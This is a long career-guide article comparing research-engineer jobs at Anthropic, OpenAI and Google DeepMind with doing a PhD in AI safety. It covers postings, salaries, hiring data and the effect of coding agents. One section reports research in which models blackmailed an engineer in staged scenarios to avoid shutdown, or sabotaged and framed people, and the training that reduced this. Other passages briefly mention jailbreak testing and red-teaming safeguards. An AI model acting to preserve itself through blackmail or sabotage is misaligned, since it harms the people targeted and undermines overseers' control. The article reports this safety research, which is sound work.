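# Research engineering at AI labs as an alternative to a PhD in AI safety

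## What a research engineer does and what a PhD trains

Technical AI safety researchers try to find out how AI systems come to behave in ways their makers did not intend, and to develop methods that prevent it. Some of this work is mathematical or conceptual, but most of the jobs are empirical and involve training existing models, testing them and studying what goes on inside them. The researchers work at universities, nonprofits, government bodies and "labs", the field's term for the companies that build the most capable models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

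A new graduate, or a software engineer with a few years of experience, can enter AI safety in two main ways. They can apply to a lab now, usually as a research engineer, who builds and runs machine-learning experiments and the systems they need. Or they can start a PhD and look for a research post afterwards. A PhD takes four to six years, according to the 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research*.

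### The work of a research engineer

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting from March 2026, lists typical projects. (Alignment means getting a model's aims and behavior to match what its developers want.) One project is to train language models to get around the team's own safety techniques, then measure how often they succeed. Another is to run experiments on debate, a proposed method in which models argue against each other so that a judge can more easily spot a bad answer. The engineer also builds tools for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and writes scripts that produce evaluation questions in bulk. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and much of safety work is making them. Some experiments contribute to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards a more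 capable model needs. By the end of June, Anthropic had shortened the title to *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) but kept the same projects.

The same list includes contributing "ideas, figures, and writing" to research papers. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world* (as of November 2026), every Anthropic paper includes engineers as authors, often as first author.

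Some research engineers mostly speed up other people's experiments. Another Anthropic posting describes infrastructure that lets researchers test a new grading rubric on small models before starting a large run. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had a small engineering group whose whole job was to support its safety researchers in this way.

In implementation roles, an engineer puts a known safety method into a production model or system. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the difficulty of building safety features into Gemini, Google's main model, lies more in implementation than in ideas. Hundreds of constraints interact, and changing one has unpredictable effects on others.

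### One experiment from question to result

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a piece of Anthropic's safety research in enough detail to follow each step. In 2025, the company had found that models from across the industry, including Claude 4, its newest model family at the time, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The team wanted to know why, and what training would stop it even in situations nobody had thought to test.

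They started with three possible explanations. The training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, or training for other abilities might have spilled over. The dispute could also have come from a gap in the safety training, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included plenty of science fiction about disloyal machines. Listing these explanations and working out what evidence would distinguish them both take research judgement. The team came to favour the third, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model was operating software tools on its own. Also, if either of the first two explanations were right, later reinforcement learning should have made the behaviour worse, and it didn't.

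To measure progress, the researchers used three "honeypots", staged scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Running such scenarios at scale and grading the transcripts is fairly ordinary engineering, though deciding what counts as misbehaviour is not.

The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and trained on those. The rate fell only to 15%, which surprised them. They then added instructions to the prompt while the model was writing its answers, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new answers, the model was more likely to reason openly about the ethics of the situation, whereas in the old ones it had often just not acted on the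 temptation. Training on the new answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on near-copies of the test had improved the score, but Kutasov and colleagues worried that it would stop the bad behavior on the test without correcting the underlying fault, and would also spoil the test as a way to detect that fault. So they built a data set that looked quite unlike the honeypots, made up of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives it. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind.

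Producing those 3 million tokens was engineering again. The team:

1. split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, into sections;
2. generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem;
3. had Claude Sonnet 4 draft the user's message;
4. had it review and improve that message;
5. generated a first answer, with extra instructions in the prompt;
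6. had the model rewrite the answer against the relevant section of the constitution.

The team then removed steps and trained again, a procedure called ablation. Without step 4 the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version. Without step 6 it was 19%, close to its starting level. Ablations are dull to run, but without this one the team wouldn't have known which of the six steps mattered. Finally, they ran a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of the versions they compared.

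Kutasov and colleagues do not record who did which part, and some decisions are hard to classify as either engineering or research. For most of these experiments, they trained on fixed transcripts and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because fixed transcripts let them try many versions of a data set quickly. That decision takes someone who knows how long each kind of run lasts and also suspects that the answer lies in the data. The suspicion draws on what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time.

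### Why the job titles overlap

Labs have traditionally hired research scientists mainly to propose and direct research, and those scientists have usually had doctorates. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short guide to the two jobs, loosely distinguishes scientists, who come up with original ideas, from engineers, who set up and run the experiments, but notes that on some teams people in either job do both.

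Before ChatGPT, most people in AI research worked at universities, and companies that started their own AI efforts adopted the academic terms "researcher" and "lab", according to *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025). Some also adopted the academic hierarchy. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave Google Brain as an example in a June 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. At Google Brain, where many of OpenAI's early staff had worked, people with PhDs were researchers, and software engineers handled data and implementation. The researchers did not feel free to write that sort of code themselves, and McGrew thinks they understood their own systems less well as a result. OpenAI therefore gave everyone the same title, member of technical staff. To show what the old arrangement would have missed, McGrew cites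 Alec Radford, one of the company's most admired researchers, who wrote his own data-scraping code and has no PhD.

Anthropic also adopted the shared title. *Join the team*, its careers page in July 2025, described the boundary between research and engineering as having "dissolved with the advent of large models". But the same page said that Anthropic designed its interviews around a split between the two, because the people it interviewed tended to be strong in either engineering or research, with few in between. It still advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers.

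Google DeepMind has moved partway towards merging its research scientist and research engineer roles. In February 2025 its safety team advertised them separately. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that they thought of the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. The formal advertisement that month was still titled *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (Google, 2026). Farquhar and Shah also expect researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, and by skill they mostly mean how much a person gets done with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little human direction.

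Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, reviewed job descriptions and company statements from six large employers and concluded that the titles mark positions on a spectrum. Piskala attributes any remaining difference between scientists and engineers to rank and pay, or to how much theory a person knows. This evidence is largely recruitment material, and a company short of engineers has reason to make engineering sound like research. But the duties in individual postings also support this conclusion. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* job, for example, involves both carrying out a research plan and engineering the infrastructure for studying models' internals, so an applicant learns more from the listed duties than from the title.

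Many of the postings list a degree "or equivalent experience", so work or research done elsewhere can substitute for the degree.

### What a doctorate consists of

A doctorate in machine learning or computer science is an apprenticeship in research. The student works under an adviser, usually a professor, who suggests or approves projects, criticises drafts and later writes references. In the United States the first year or two also includes courses. After that the student spends most of the time on research and tries to publish it, mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. The student finishes by writing a thesis, a long account of original work that a committee has to accept. It often combines papers the student has already published.

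PhD students start gaining research experience before admission. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) estimated that applicants needed roughly one first-author workshop paper and one third-author paper at a major conference to have a decent chance at a top-20 programme. Some applicants work as research assistants for a year or more to reach that level.

A PhD student practises choosing a question and staying with it. 80,000 Hours says that setting and carrying out one's own research agenda is probably the main benefit of the degree. Students work alone for long stretches, with little feedback and a great deal of freedom, and Rogers-Smith observes that it is hard to get fired. Much depends on the adviser, whose quality is difficult to judge from outside, and a student can end up tied to a topic that no longer seems worth the effort.

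Engineering gets less attention in a PhD. Rogers-Smith says academia is generally a poor place to learn it, because fellow students are rarely excellent engineers and advisers rarely invest in teaching it. Shah has said that experiments went faster and tools broke less often during his PhD than at Google DeepMind. By far the biggest reason, he said, was that his doctoral research did not need massive amounts of computing power. A doctoral student may run many small experiments in the time a lab team needs for a large one, but learns little about running large ones.

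"Safety PhD" is an informal name for a doctorate whose research aims to make AI systems safer. Shah did one at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what that person wants. Plenty of relevant research isn't labelled as safety. 80,000 Hours mentions interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and backdoor learning, the study of hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A student in an ordinary machine-learning group can therefore be doing a safety PhD even if their adviser never uses the term.

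People who want to do mentored research without doing a PhD can apply for a safety fellowship, which lasts a few months. Labs and safety organisations also use these fellowships to find people to hire. Anthropic runs one that offers funding and mentorship regardless of previous experience, and one group started in July 2026.

### Contributors and leads

Because the titles are so loose, roles are easier to distinguish by what a person decides. Rogers-Smith, borrowing heavily from a career guide by Shah, separates research leads from research contributors. A research lead generates and selects ideas, decides what to do with the results and supervises others, while a research contributor carries out research that others direct. Leads are valuable mainly because they pick good projects, and contributors mainly because they execute projects quickly and well. In empirical research, leads need strong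 research taste and can manage with moderate programming skill, while contributors need strong programming skill and can manage with moderate research taste.

The blackmail experiment contains both kinds of work. A contributor gets six stages of data generation to run reliably, while a lead decides to set aside a training set that had already cut the rate to about 1%, because that success might not reflect a real improvement. The person running the experiment will probably make many smaller choices that fall between the two, such as which step to remove first. Rogers-Smith concedes that nobody can separate the two roles completely.

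MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, draws a related distinction in its interview studies between iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, and connectors, who create new agendas. A lead need not be a connector, since someone can choose projects and supervise people for years within someone else's agenda.

Neither distinction matches job titles exactly. In 2022, both scientists and engineers at DeepMind could lead projects if they persuaded a manager and some collaborators, but the company expected only scientists to do so. Google DeepMind's safety team described a similar rule in 2025: people generally chose their own work, provided they could convince Shah that it might plausibly reduce risk and could find enough colleagues to join in. An engineer there could therefore become a lead without a change of title.

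## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask for, and which posts still favour a doctorate

The three labs' research job postings list the education and experience they want, and usually the salary in the United States. Readers who skim a posting can wrongly conclude that the job requires a doctorate. They can also underestimate the requirements when a posting doesn't mention a doctorate, since some of these postings ask for things that are harder to get than one.

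### How to read a posting

Google DeepMind posted *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026) in London on 25 July. The engineer would build systems that detect misbehaviour and misuse in models the public already uses. The post requires at least a bachelor's degree "or equivalent practical experience", plus three years of building and shipping technical products and some experience with large language models. Google lists a master's degree or PhD only under "preferred qualifications".

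Someone who meets the minimum qualifications can apply. The company presumably uses the preferred qualifications to choose among those applicants, and they can be somewhat unrealistic. The same list, for example, includes three years of writing code and running experiments with coding agents, which few people can have had by July 2026.

Even the bachelor's degree is optional, but Google doesn't define how much experience is equivalent, so applicants have to argue that theirs is enough. On its careers page (as of November 2026), Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé, which gives some idea of what might persuade a lab.

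The experience requirements usually matter more than the degree requirement. Requiring three years of shipping products excludes nearly all new graduates, even those with excellent degrees. It might also exclude new PhDs, because writing a thesis doesn't count as shipping a product.

It's best to read the posting on the lab's own site, because job boards add their own labels, which can contradict the posting. In July, the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, listed Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) on its job board with the label "Degree Required: PhD". But Google accepts equivalent practical experience, according to its text further down the same page. Another board gave the salary for Anthropic's alignment job as "$350,000 – $350,000", but the range in the text went up to $500,000.

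In January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post had a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000. By 21 July, Anthropic had raised the range to $350,000 to $850,000, but the description of a good candidate was the same.

### Anthropic

In its alignment posting of March 2026, Anthropic wrote that candidates need not have "formal certifications or education credentials". Further down, it required at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The allowance for equivalent experience mostly reconciles the two statements. The degree requirement is standard text that also appears in the company's other research postings. By 30 June, Anthropic had loosened that text to "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", and added that the years of experience it requires depend on the level of the job.

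The alignment team's list of criteria is more demanding than the degree requirement. It describes a good candidate as having significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience contributing to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research. Having written papers is only a bonus. A strong software engineer who has never worked on a research project would lack the empirical research experience, but could gain it through a safety fellowship or a serious independent project.

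Anthropic advertised the London version of the job at £250,000 to £270,000 in January 2026, but warned that it was prioritising San Francisco and might not reply to applicants unless they were an unusually strong fit.

Anthropic doesn't mention a PhD in its interpretability posting either, although the job has "scientist" in its title. It asks for a strong record of scientific research "in any field" and some work on interpretability. Most people with a strong research record in physics or biology built it during a doctorate, so this posting probably favours PhDs quite heavily, even though people without one can apply.

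Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* post, from January 2026, is an exception. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Under "qualifications", the post lists a master's degree or PhD, with no alternative, but the standard text at the bottom still says a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The spring version, titled *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026), had the same contradiction and listed a salary range of $350,000 to $850,000.

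Anthropic doesn't explain which line takes precedence. Most likely, the team wants the higher degree and the bachelor's degree is the company's general minimum. Anthropic also encourages people to apply if they don't meet every qualification, so someone who has trained large models but has no master's degree loses little by applying. The job is mainly about building the next model, though Anthropic describes it as part of making such systems safe, so the post is better evidence of how the company hires for pre-training than of how it hires for safety research.

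### OpenAI

OpenAI's postings are undated and list everything it wants from an applicant under one heading, "You might thrive in this role if you", with no separate list of minimum requirements. Four of its safety postings show how much the wording about degrees varies.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* post, on its site in November 2026, is the most academic of the four. It lists "a PhD or equivalent experience in research" in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. Research experience is narrower than Google's "practical experience", so five years of building web services presumably wouldn't count. But OpenAI describes the job as "Research Engineer / Research Scientist" and wants strong engineering skills, particularly in large machine-learning systems.

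OpenAI describes a PhD, master's degree or equivalent experience as "nice to have but not required" for its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* post. This is a senior job, in which the researcher demonstrates how future models could go wrong and red-teams the company's safeguards, attacking them to find weaknesses. OpenAI asks for at least four years in red-teaming, security research or a related field. It also wants a strong research record, which can consist of publications, open-source projects or "high-impact internal work". The last option matters to engineers, whose best research may be work their company never published.

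The other two postings name no degree. OpenAI wants its *Researcher, Alignment Science* to have hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models, and to need little day-to-day supervision. It also asks for a record of solving hard technical problems, for example in competitive programming or mathematics contests, which people can enter as teenagers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role is about whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI wants the same hands-on experience for this role, plus depth in alignment, interpretability or a neighbouring field. Earlier work on chains of thought is welcome but optional. A fifth posting, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, also names no degree.

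These jobs are still hard to get without research experience. In its *Researcher, Alignment* and monitorability postings, OpenAI looks for someone who can take a vague question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, run the experiment and decide what the evidence supports. A good PhD student learns to do this, but OpenAI doesn't require applicants to have learned it at a university.

### Google DeepMind

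Google DeepMind's main safety team advertised for research engineers in London on 23 July 2026 and in the United States on 14 August. Both posts require a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience; three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research; and some experience working with research teams. Experience in safety research and in training large models is preferred but not required. The US post pays $174,000 to $253,000, plus a bonus and equity.

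The three years can be in research, so time spent on a doctorate plausibly counts towards them, although Google doesn't say so. A new graduate with only a bachelor's degree would normally not meet the requirement.

In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah of the Google DeepMind team wrote that they had no single type of person in mind, and that applicants don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers because some roles depend more on engineering skill. In 2025, the team had already invited strong software engineers with some machine-learning background to apply, and Google DeepMind expected its first batch of hires to be mostly engineers.

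Farquhar and Shah especially want people who start things without being told to, work well with others, and share the team's concerns. Sharing those concerns means taking seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might come soon and threaten humanity's survival. They find this hard to judge from a CV, so they ask for a short note with one paragraph on why the applicant would be a good fit and another on why they want to join. Applicants whose past jobs had nothing to do with such risks need to explain the change of direction.

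The next step is a short screening interview without the usual coding puzzles. A fairly small number of people then have about four longer interviews, and may use coding agents in all the engineering ones. A very small number go on to meet particular teams. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months.

Google DeepMind also hires scientists without asking for a doctorate. Its post *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), dated 15 June, requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent and has the same salary range as the research engineer posts. But it also requires experience in "a frontier AI research and development environment" and in the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones). Someone outside the field can apply for a PhD next winter, but people usually get frontier lab experience only by being hired at one. The job therefore suits a research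 engineer seeking a promotion or a sideways move, and is harder for an outsider to get than most jobs that mention a doctorate.

The senior posts are more traditional. In *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 10 June, Google DeepMind asks for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years in machine learning and language modelling, and at least one scientific publication. (Post-training is the later training that shapes how a finished model behaves.) The publication requirement may be stricter than the PhD requirement, because it has no "or equivalent" option. Research engineers can meet it if their lab names them as authors on its papers, but six years of unpublished infrastructure work isn't enough.

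For the Toronto job, which isn't specifically about safety, Google DeepMind asks for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, plus two years of leading a research agenda. It also asks for a PhD or equivalent practical experience for a job without "senior" in the title, *Research Scientist, Evaluations, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 11 June, plus four years of experience with research agendas across several teams or projects.

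### Where the labs still name a doctorate

The table gives the degree line, the most demanding other requirements and the base salary for each of the main postings.

| Lab and post | Date | Degree | Experience | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment | 30 June 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Significant engineering; some empirical AI research | $350,000–$500,000 |
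| Anthropic, Research Scientist, Interpretability | 21 July 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Strong research record in any field; some interpretability | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic, Research Engineer, Pre-training | January 2026 | Master's or PhD (standard text: bachelor's or equivalent) | Building complex software systems | $340,000–$425,000 |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Alignment | On site November 2026 | PhD or equivalent research experience | Large machine-learning systems | $295,000–$500,000 |
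| OpenAI, Researcher, Misalignment Research | Undated | Optional | Four years in a safety or security field; research record | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Alignment Science | Undated | None named | Hands-on work with large models; technical problem-solving | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability | Undated | None named | Hands-on work with large models; depth in a related field | $250,000–$445,000 |
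| Google DeepMind, Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment | 14 August 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Three years in software or machine learning | $174,000–$253,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control | 15 June 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Frontier AI development; frontier model risk | $174,000–$253,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training | 10 June 2026 | PhD or equivalent | Six years; at least one publication | $262,000–$365,000 |
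| Google DeepMind, Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI | 26 July 2026 | PhD or equivalent | Two years leading a research agenda | C$185,000–C$191,000 |

None of these safety postings strictly requires a PhD. The labs mention one mostly for scientists with several years of research experience, and occasionally for pre-training or for a broad alignment job like OpenAI's. For safety research engineers, they ask for a bachelor's degree at most and look instead for experience building software or working with large models. A few postings, such as Anthropic's for interpretability, fall in between because the labs ask for a research record without specifying where it should come from.

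Theoretical posts favour a doctorate more than empirical ones do. An engineer can demonstrate empirical skill by running a good experiment on a rented computer, but few people learn enough mathematics to prove new theorems without going to graduate school. An older posting from outside the three labs, *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, describes the typical candidate as having a PhD in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics. It doesn't require the diploma itself, but it does require a record of mathematical research that includes original, non-trivial theorems, which in practice is close to requiring the doctorate.

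OpenAI goes further in *Research Scientist, Mathematical Sciences*, an undated posting for a job outside safety, which seeks people with a current or recent academic position. Someone who wants to do mathematical alignment research should probably treat the PhD as the normal route, and will find little guidance in the labs' postings for engineers.

### Who gets hired

A posting shows who may apply, but the people a lab hires can be quite different. The number of postings is also a poor guide to the number of jobs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) note in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that one research engineer listing might lead to ten hires, one or none. They also found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, so a long careers page can contain few research jobs.

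Anthropic says on its careers page that about half its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine-learning experience before they joined, and some employees never went to college. It advises engineers to apply as engineers, saying they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else.

"Half have PhDs" doesn't show whether a doctorate helps unless we also know what share of applicants have one. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 people apply to Anthropic, 200 of them with PhDs, and that it hires 20, half of them with PhDs. Then 10 of the 200 applicants with PhDs are hired (5%), compared with 10 of the 800 without (1.25%), so an applicant with a doctorate is four times as likely to be hired.

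If instead half the applicants had PhDs, the two groups would do equally well, and if 60% did, those with PhDs would do worse. None of the three labs appears to publish the actual share, so Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether a doctorate helps. Even a fourfold advantage wouldn't prove that the degree caused it. People with PhDs tend to have more papers and more research experience, and an applicant who got those elsewhere might do just as well.

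The figure may also be too high for engineers. Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* reports a June 2026 count of public LinkedIn profiles, in which 13.7% of 1,680 people in engineering jobs at Anthropic, or about 230, held a doctorate. For half of all technical staff to have PhDs, Anthropic would need at least 1,220 technical employees outside that sample, even if every one of them had a doctorate.

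The gap between the careers-page figure and this count is wide. The careers-page figure might date from when the company was much smaller, or people might leave degrees off their profiles. The sorting of engineers from researchers could also be unreliable, since most of these engineers have the same job title as the researchers. This is a second-hand account of one person's count, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage. If 13.7% of engineering hires had PhDs and, as in the invented example, 20% of applicants did, applicants with doctorates would be only about two-thirds as likely to get the job as the rest.

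In the same count, the engineers had a median of 12.2 years of experience before joining, and only 50 of the 1,680 had less than three. The half of the technical staff who were new to machine learning therefore probably include many people who had been writing software for a decade, so their hiring is little encouragement to a 22-year-old without a PhD.

The sample covers all kinds of engineers, and safety researchers are presumably a small part of it, though according to Machine Heart the typical young recruit goes straight into reinforcement learning or safety. Of the 172 engineers with less than six years of experience, half had interned at places like Google, Meta or leading trading firms, and 6% (about ten people) had done alignment fellowships such as MATS.

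## Why labs ran short of engineers, and what coding agents have changed

Andy Jones (2021), an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work. Anthropic was less than a year old at the time. People in the field have continued to call engineering the bottleneck, but the skills they mean have changed. By 2024 labs mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly, and by the end of 2025 they were short of people who could supervise others or get a safety method into a finished model.

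### Why experiments on large models needed engineers

Jones traces the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, people worried about AI could do little more than predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 wasn't especially dangerous, but it plausibly had some of the faults that later systems would have, so researchers could look for those faults in a real model and try to fix them. To do that, they needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had worked on anything that size.

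Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each they take up 350 gigabytes, and Nvidia's best AI chip in 2021 held 80. The usual training method also stores several other figures for every parameter, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes. That would fill 35 chips before the model processes any text. Engineers therefore have to split the model across many machines, have them exchange partial results at every step, and save progress often enough that one broken chip doesn't ruin the run. This is distributed-systems work, and mistakes in it can be hard to spot. If a run finishes without crashing but its numbers are slightly wrong, it can lead a team to a false conclusion about safety.

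Researchers used to write a quick prototype, and engineers cleaned it up. Jones thought this had stopped working because the prototype itself now took serious engineering. For example, one of Anthropic's most research-focused employees had just spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call each other.

One reader was surprised by the shortage because most people at the effective altruism meetups they had attended in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many of them didn't know about the need, that they tended to lack experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" engineers. Knowledge of machine learning mattered less, and Jones guessed that an engineer with the right mathematics could learn enough of it in a few months.

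### What labs told MATS in 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews about hiring needs for MATS, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They published the results that May as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Interviewees at the labs most wanted to hire experienced iterators with a strong machine-learning background. Their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments to run and many questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. A good iterator can take one of those questions, choose a first experiment, look at the result and go straight on to the next.

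Iterators program quickly, but they also have research taste, which yams and colleagues say they develop by running many experiments and discussing them with other researchers. They also say that iterators often come from industry or academia. A PhD could therefore produce an iterator. But virtually every job at a lab also required very strong software skills, because many developers would "risk drowning" in such a large codebase.

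Few organisations wanted connectors, so PhD students hoping to be hired to set new agendas had few openings. The interviewees disagreed about what the organisations would need in future.

MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews himself. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and its main work is training the people they hire. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives no count of how many interviewees held each view. The findings are best read as the informed opinion of a few dozen insiders.

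This time the technical organisations complained mainly of a shortage of senior people who could supervise. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to spend still turned promising people away and hired those who needed little help. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but no permission to add staff.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, described the same strain around the start of 2026 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size every year, and he believed one person there had 18 direct reports. Hiring managers in that position ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon take on some management too. People straight out of university usually struggle to show this, however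 well they code.

MATS Research also found that the labs treat safety research and implementation as separate tracks. Implementation takes senior software skills that people normally build over years in industry, and nobody can learn the work outside a frontier lab. The labs therefore rely heavily on engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems, so a lab can be badly short of implementers and still offer few of those jobs to outsiders.

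### Getting a known method into Gemini

In an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin dates to 4 December 2025, Rohin Shah said that over the previous year or two his Google DeepMind team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. The team was putting more weight on software engineering and less on machine-learning research.

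Suppose the team has a data set that makes Gemini less likely to deceive its users. Shah says adding data to post-training is one of the easier changes to make, but sometimes the model then gets worse at something unrelated and the team can't use the data. The engineer has to find out what got worse, which could be anything from speed to the handling of a particular language, and may have to change the data and retrain several times. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix every problem.

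Some of this work is research. To know whether the change succeeded, the engineer needs a good evaluation, and has to avoid adjusting the data in ways that raise the score without improving the model's behaviour. Shah told 80,000 Hours that this is why research taste and conceptual ability still mattered.

He also said that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and that it would probably hold fewer open calls because a flood of AI-assisted applications had made them such a pain. The team still held one in July 2026, in which Google DeepMind said it expected to put an increasing fraction of its effort into implementing its research. Outsiders could apply, so the labs don't fill every job of this kind from inside.

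### What coding agents do to the argument

If labs were short of engineers because experiments take so much code, AI systems that write code should ease the shortage. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, and it has a coding product to sell, but even a much smaller gain would change what a team needs from a new hire.

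Agents have also done work that looks very much like an iterator's. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

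Coding agents still need supervision on ordinary research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

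The people MATS Research interviewed said that senior engineers notice when a coding agent has designed something badly and correct it, whereas juniors often accept the code and end up with a tangled program that somebody has to rewrite. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more people with the judgement and research taste to direct AI systems. If they are right, new engineers will lose much of the routine work that taught their predecessors to judge code.

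Experienced engineers may not keep this advantage. The complaint about tangled code dates from late 2025, when many staff at Anthropic also thought Claude's code was worse than their own. By mid-2026 the company judged the two roughly equal and expected Claude's code to be better within a year. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that young people have a strong chance of being unusually good with the newest tools, because they use them constantly and nobody has had them for long.

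Coding agents have changed how labs test engineers. Google DeepMind's safety team lets candidates use agents in its engineering interviews and expects most who choose not to will fail. Since early 2024, Anthropic's performance engineering team has used a take-home test in which candidates speed up code for a simulated AI chip. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that more than 1,000 people have completed it and dozens of them now work at the company. Anthropic has revised the test three times because Claude kept catching up with applicants, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*, which says that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best candidates within the two-hour limit. The latest version uses unusual constraints borrowed from programming puzzles. Someone who spends a year practising for timed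 coding tests may find that labs no longer use that kind of interview when they apply.

### Whether research taste will stay scarce

A doctorate might seem safer if agents take over the execution, because it trains people to choose questions. Most of the technical organisations in the late 2025 interviews did expect connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS Research commented under the findings that labs still wanted iterators, but ones with "extreme research taste". MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 conclusions had held up.

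Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of research taste directly. They wrote eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming skill, they had the model or person under test describe each experiment in words to a fixed coding agent, which ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

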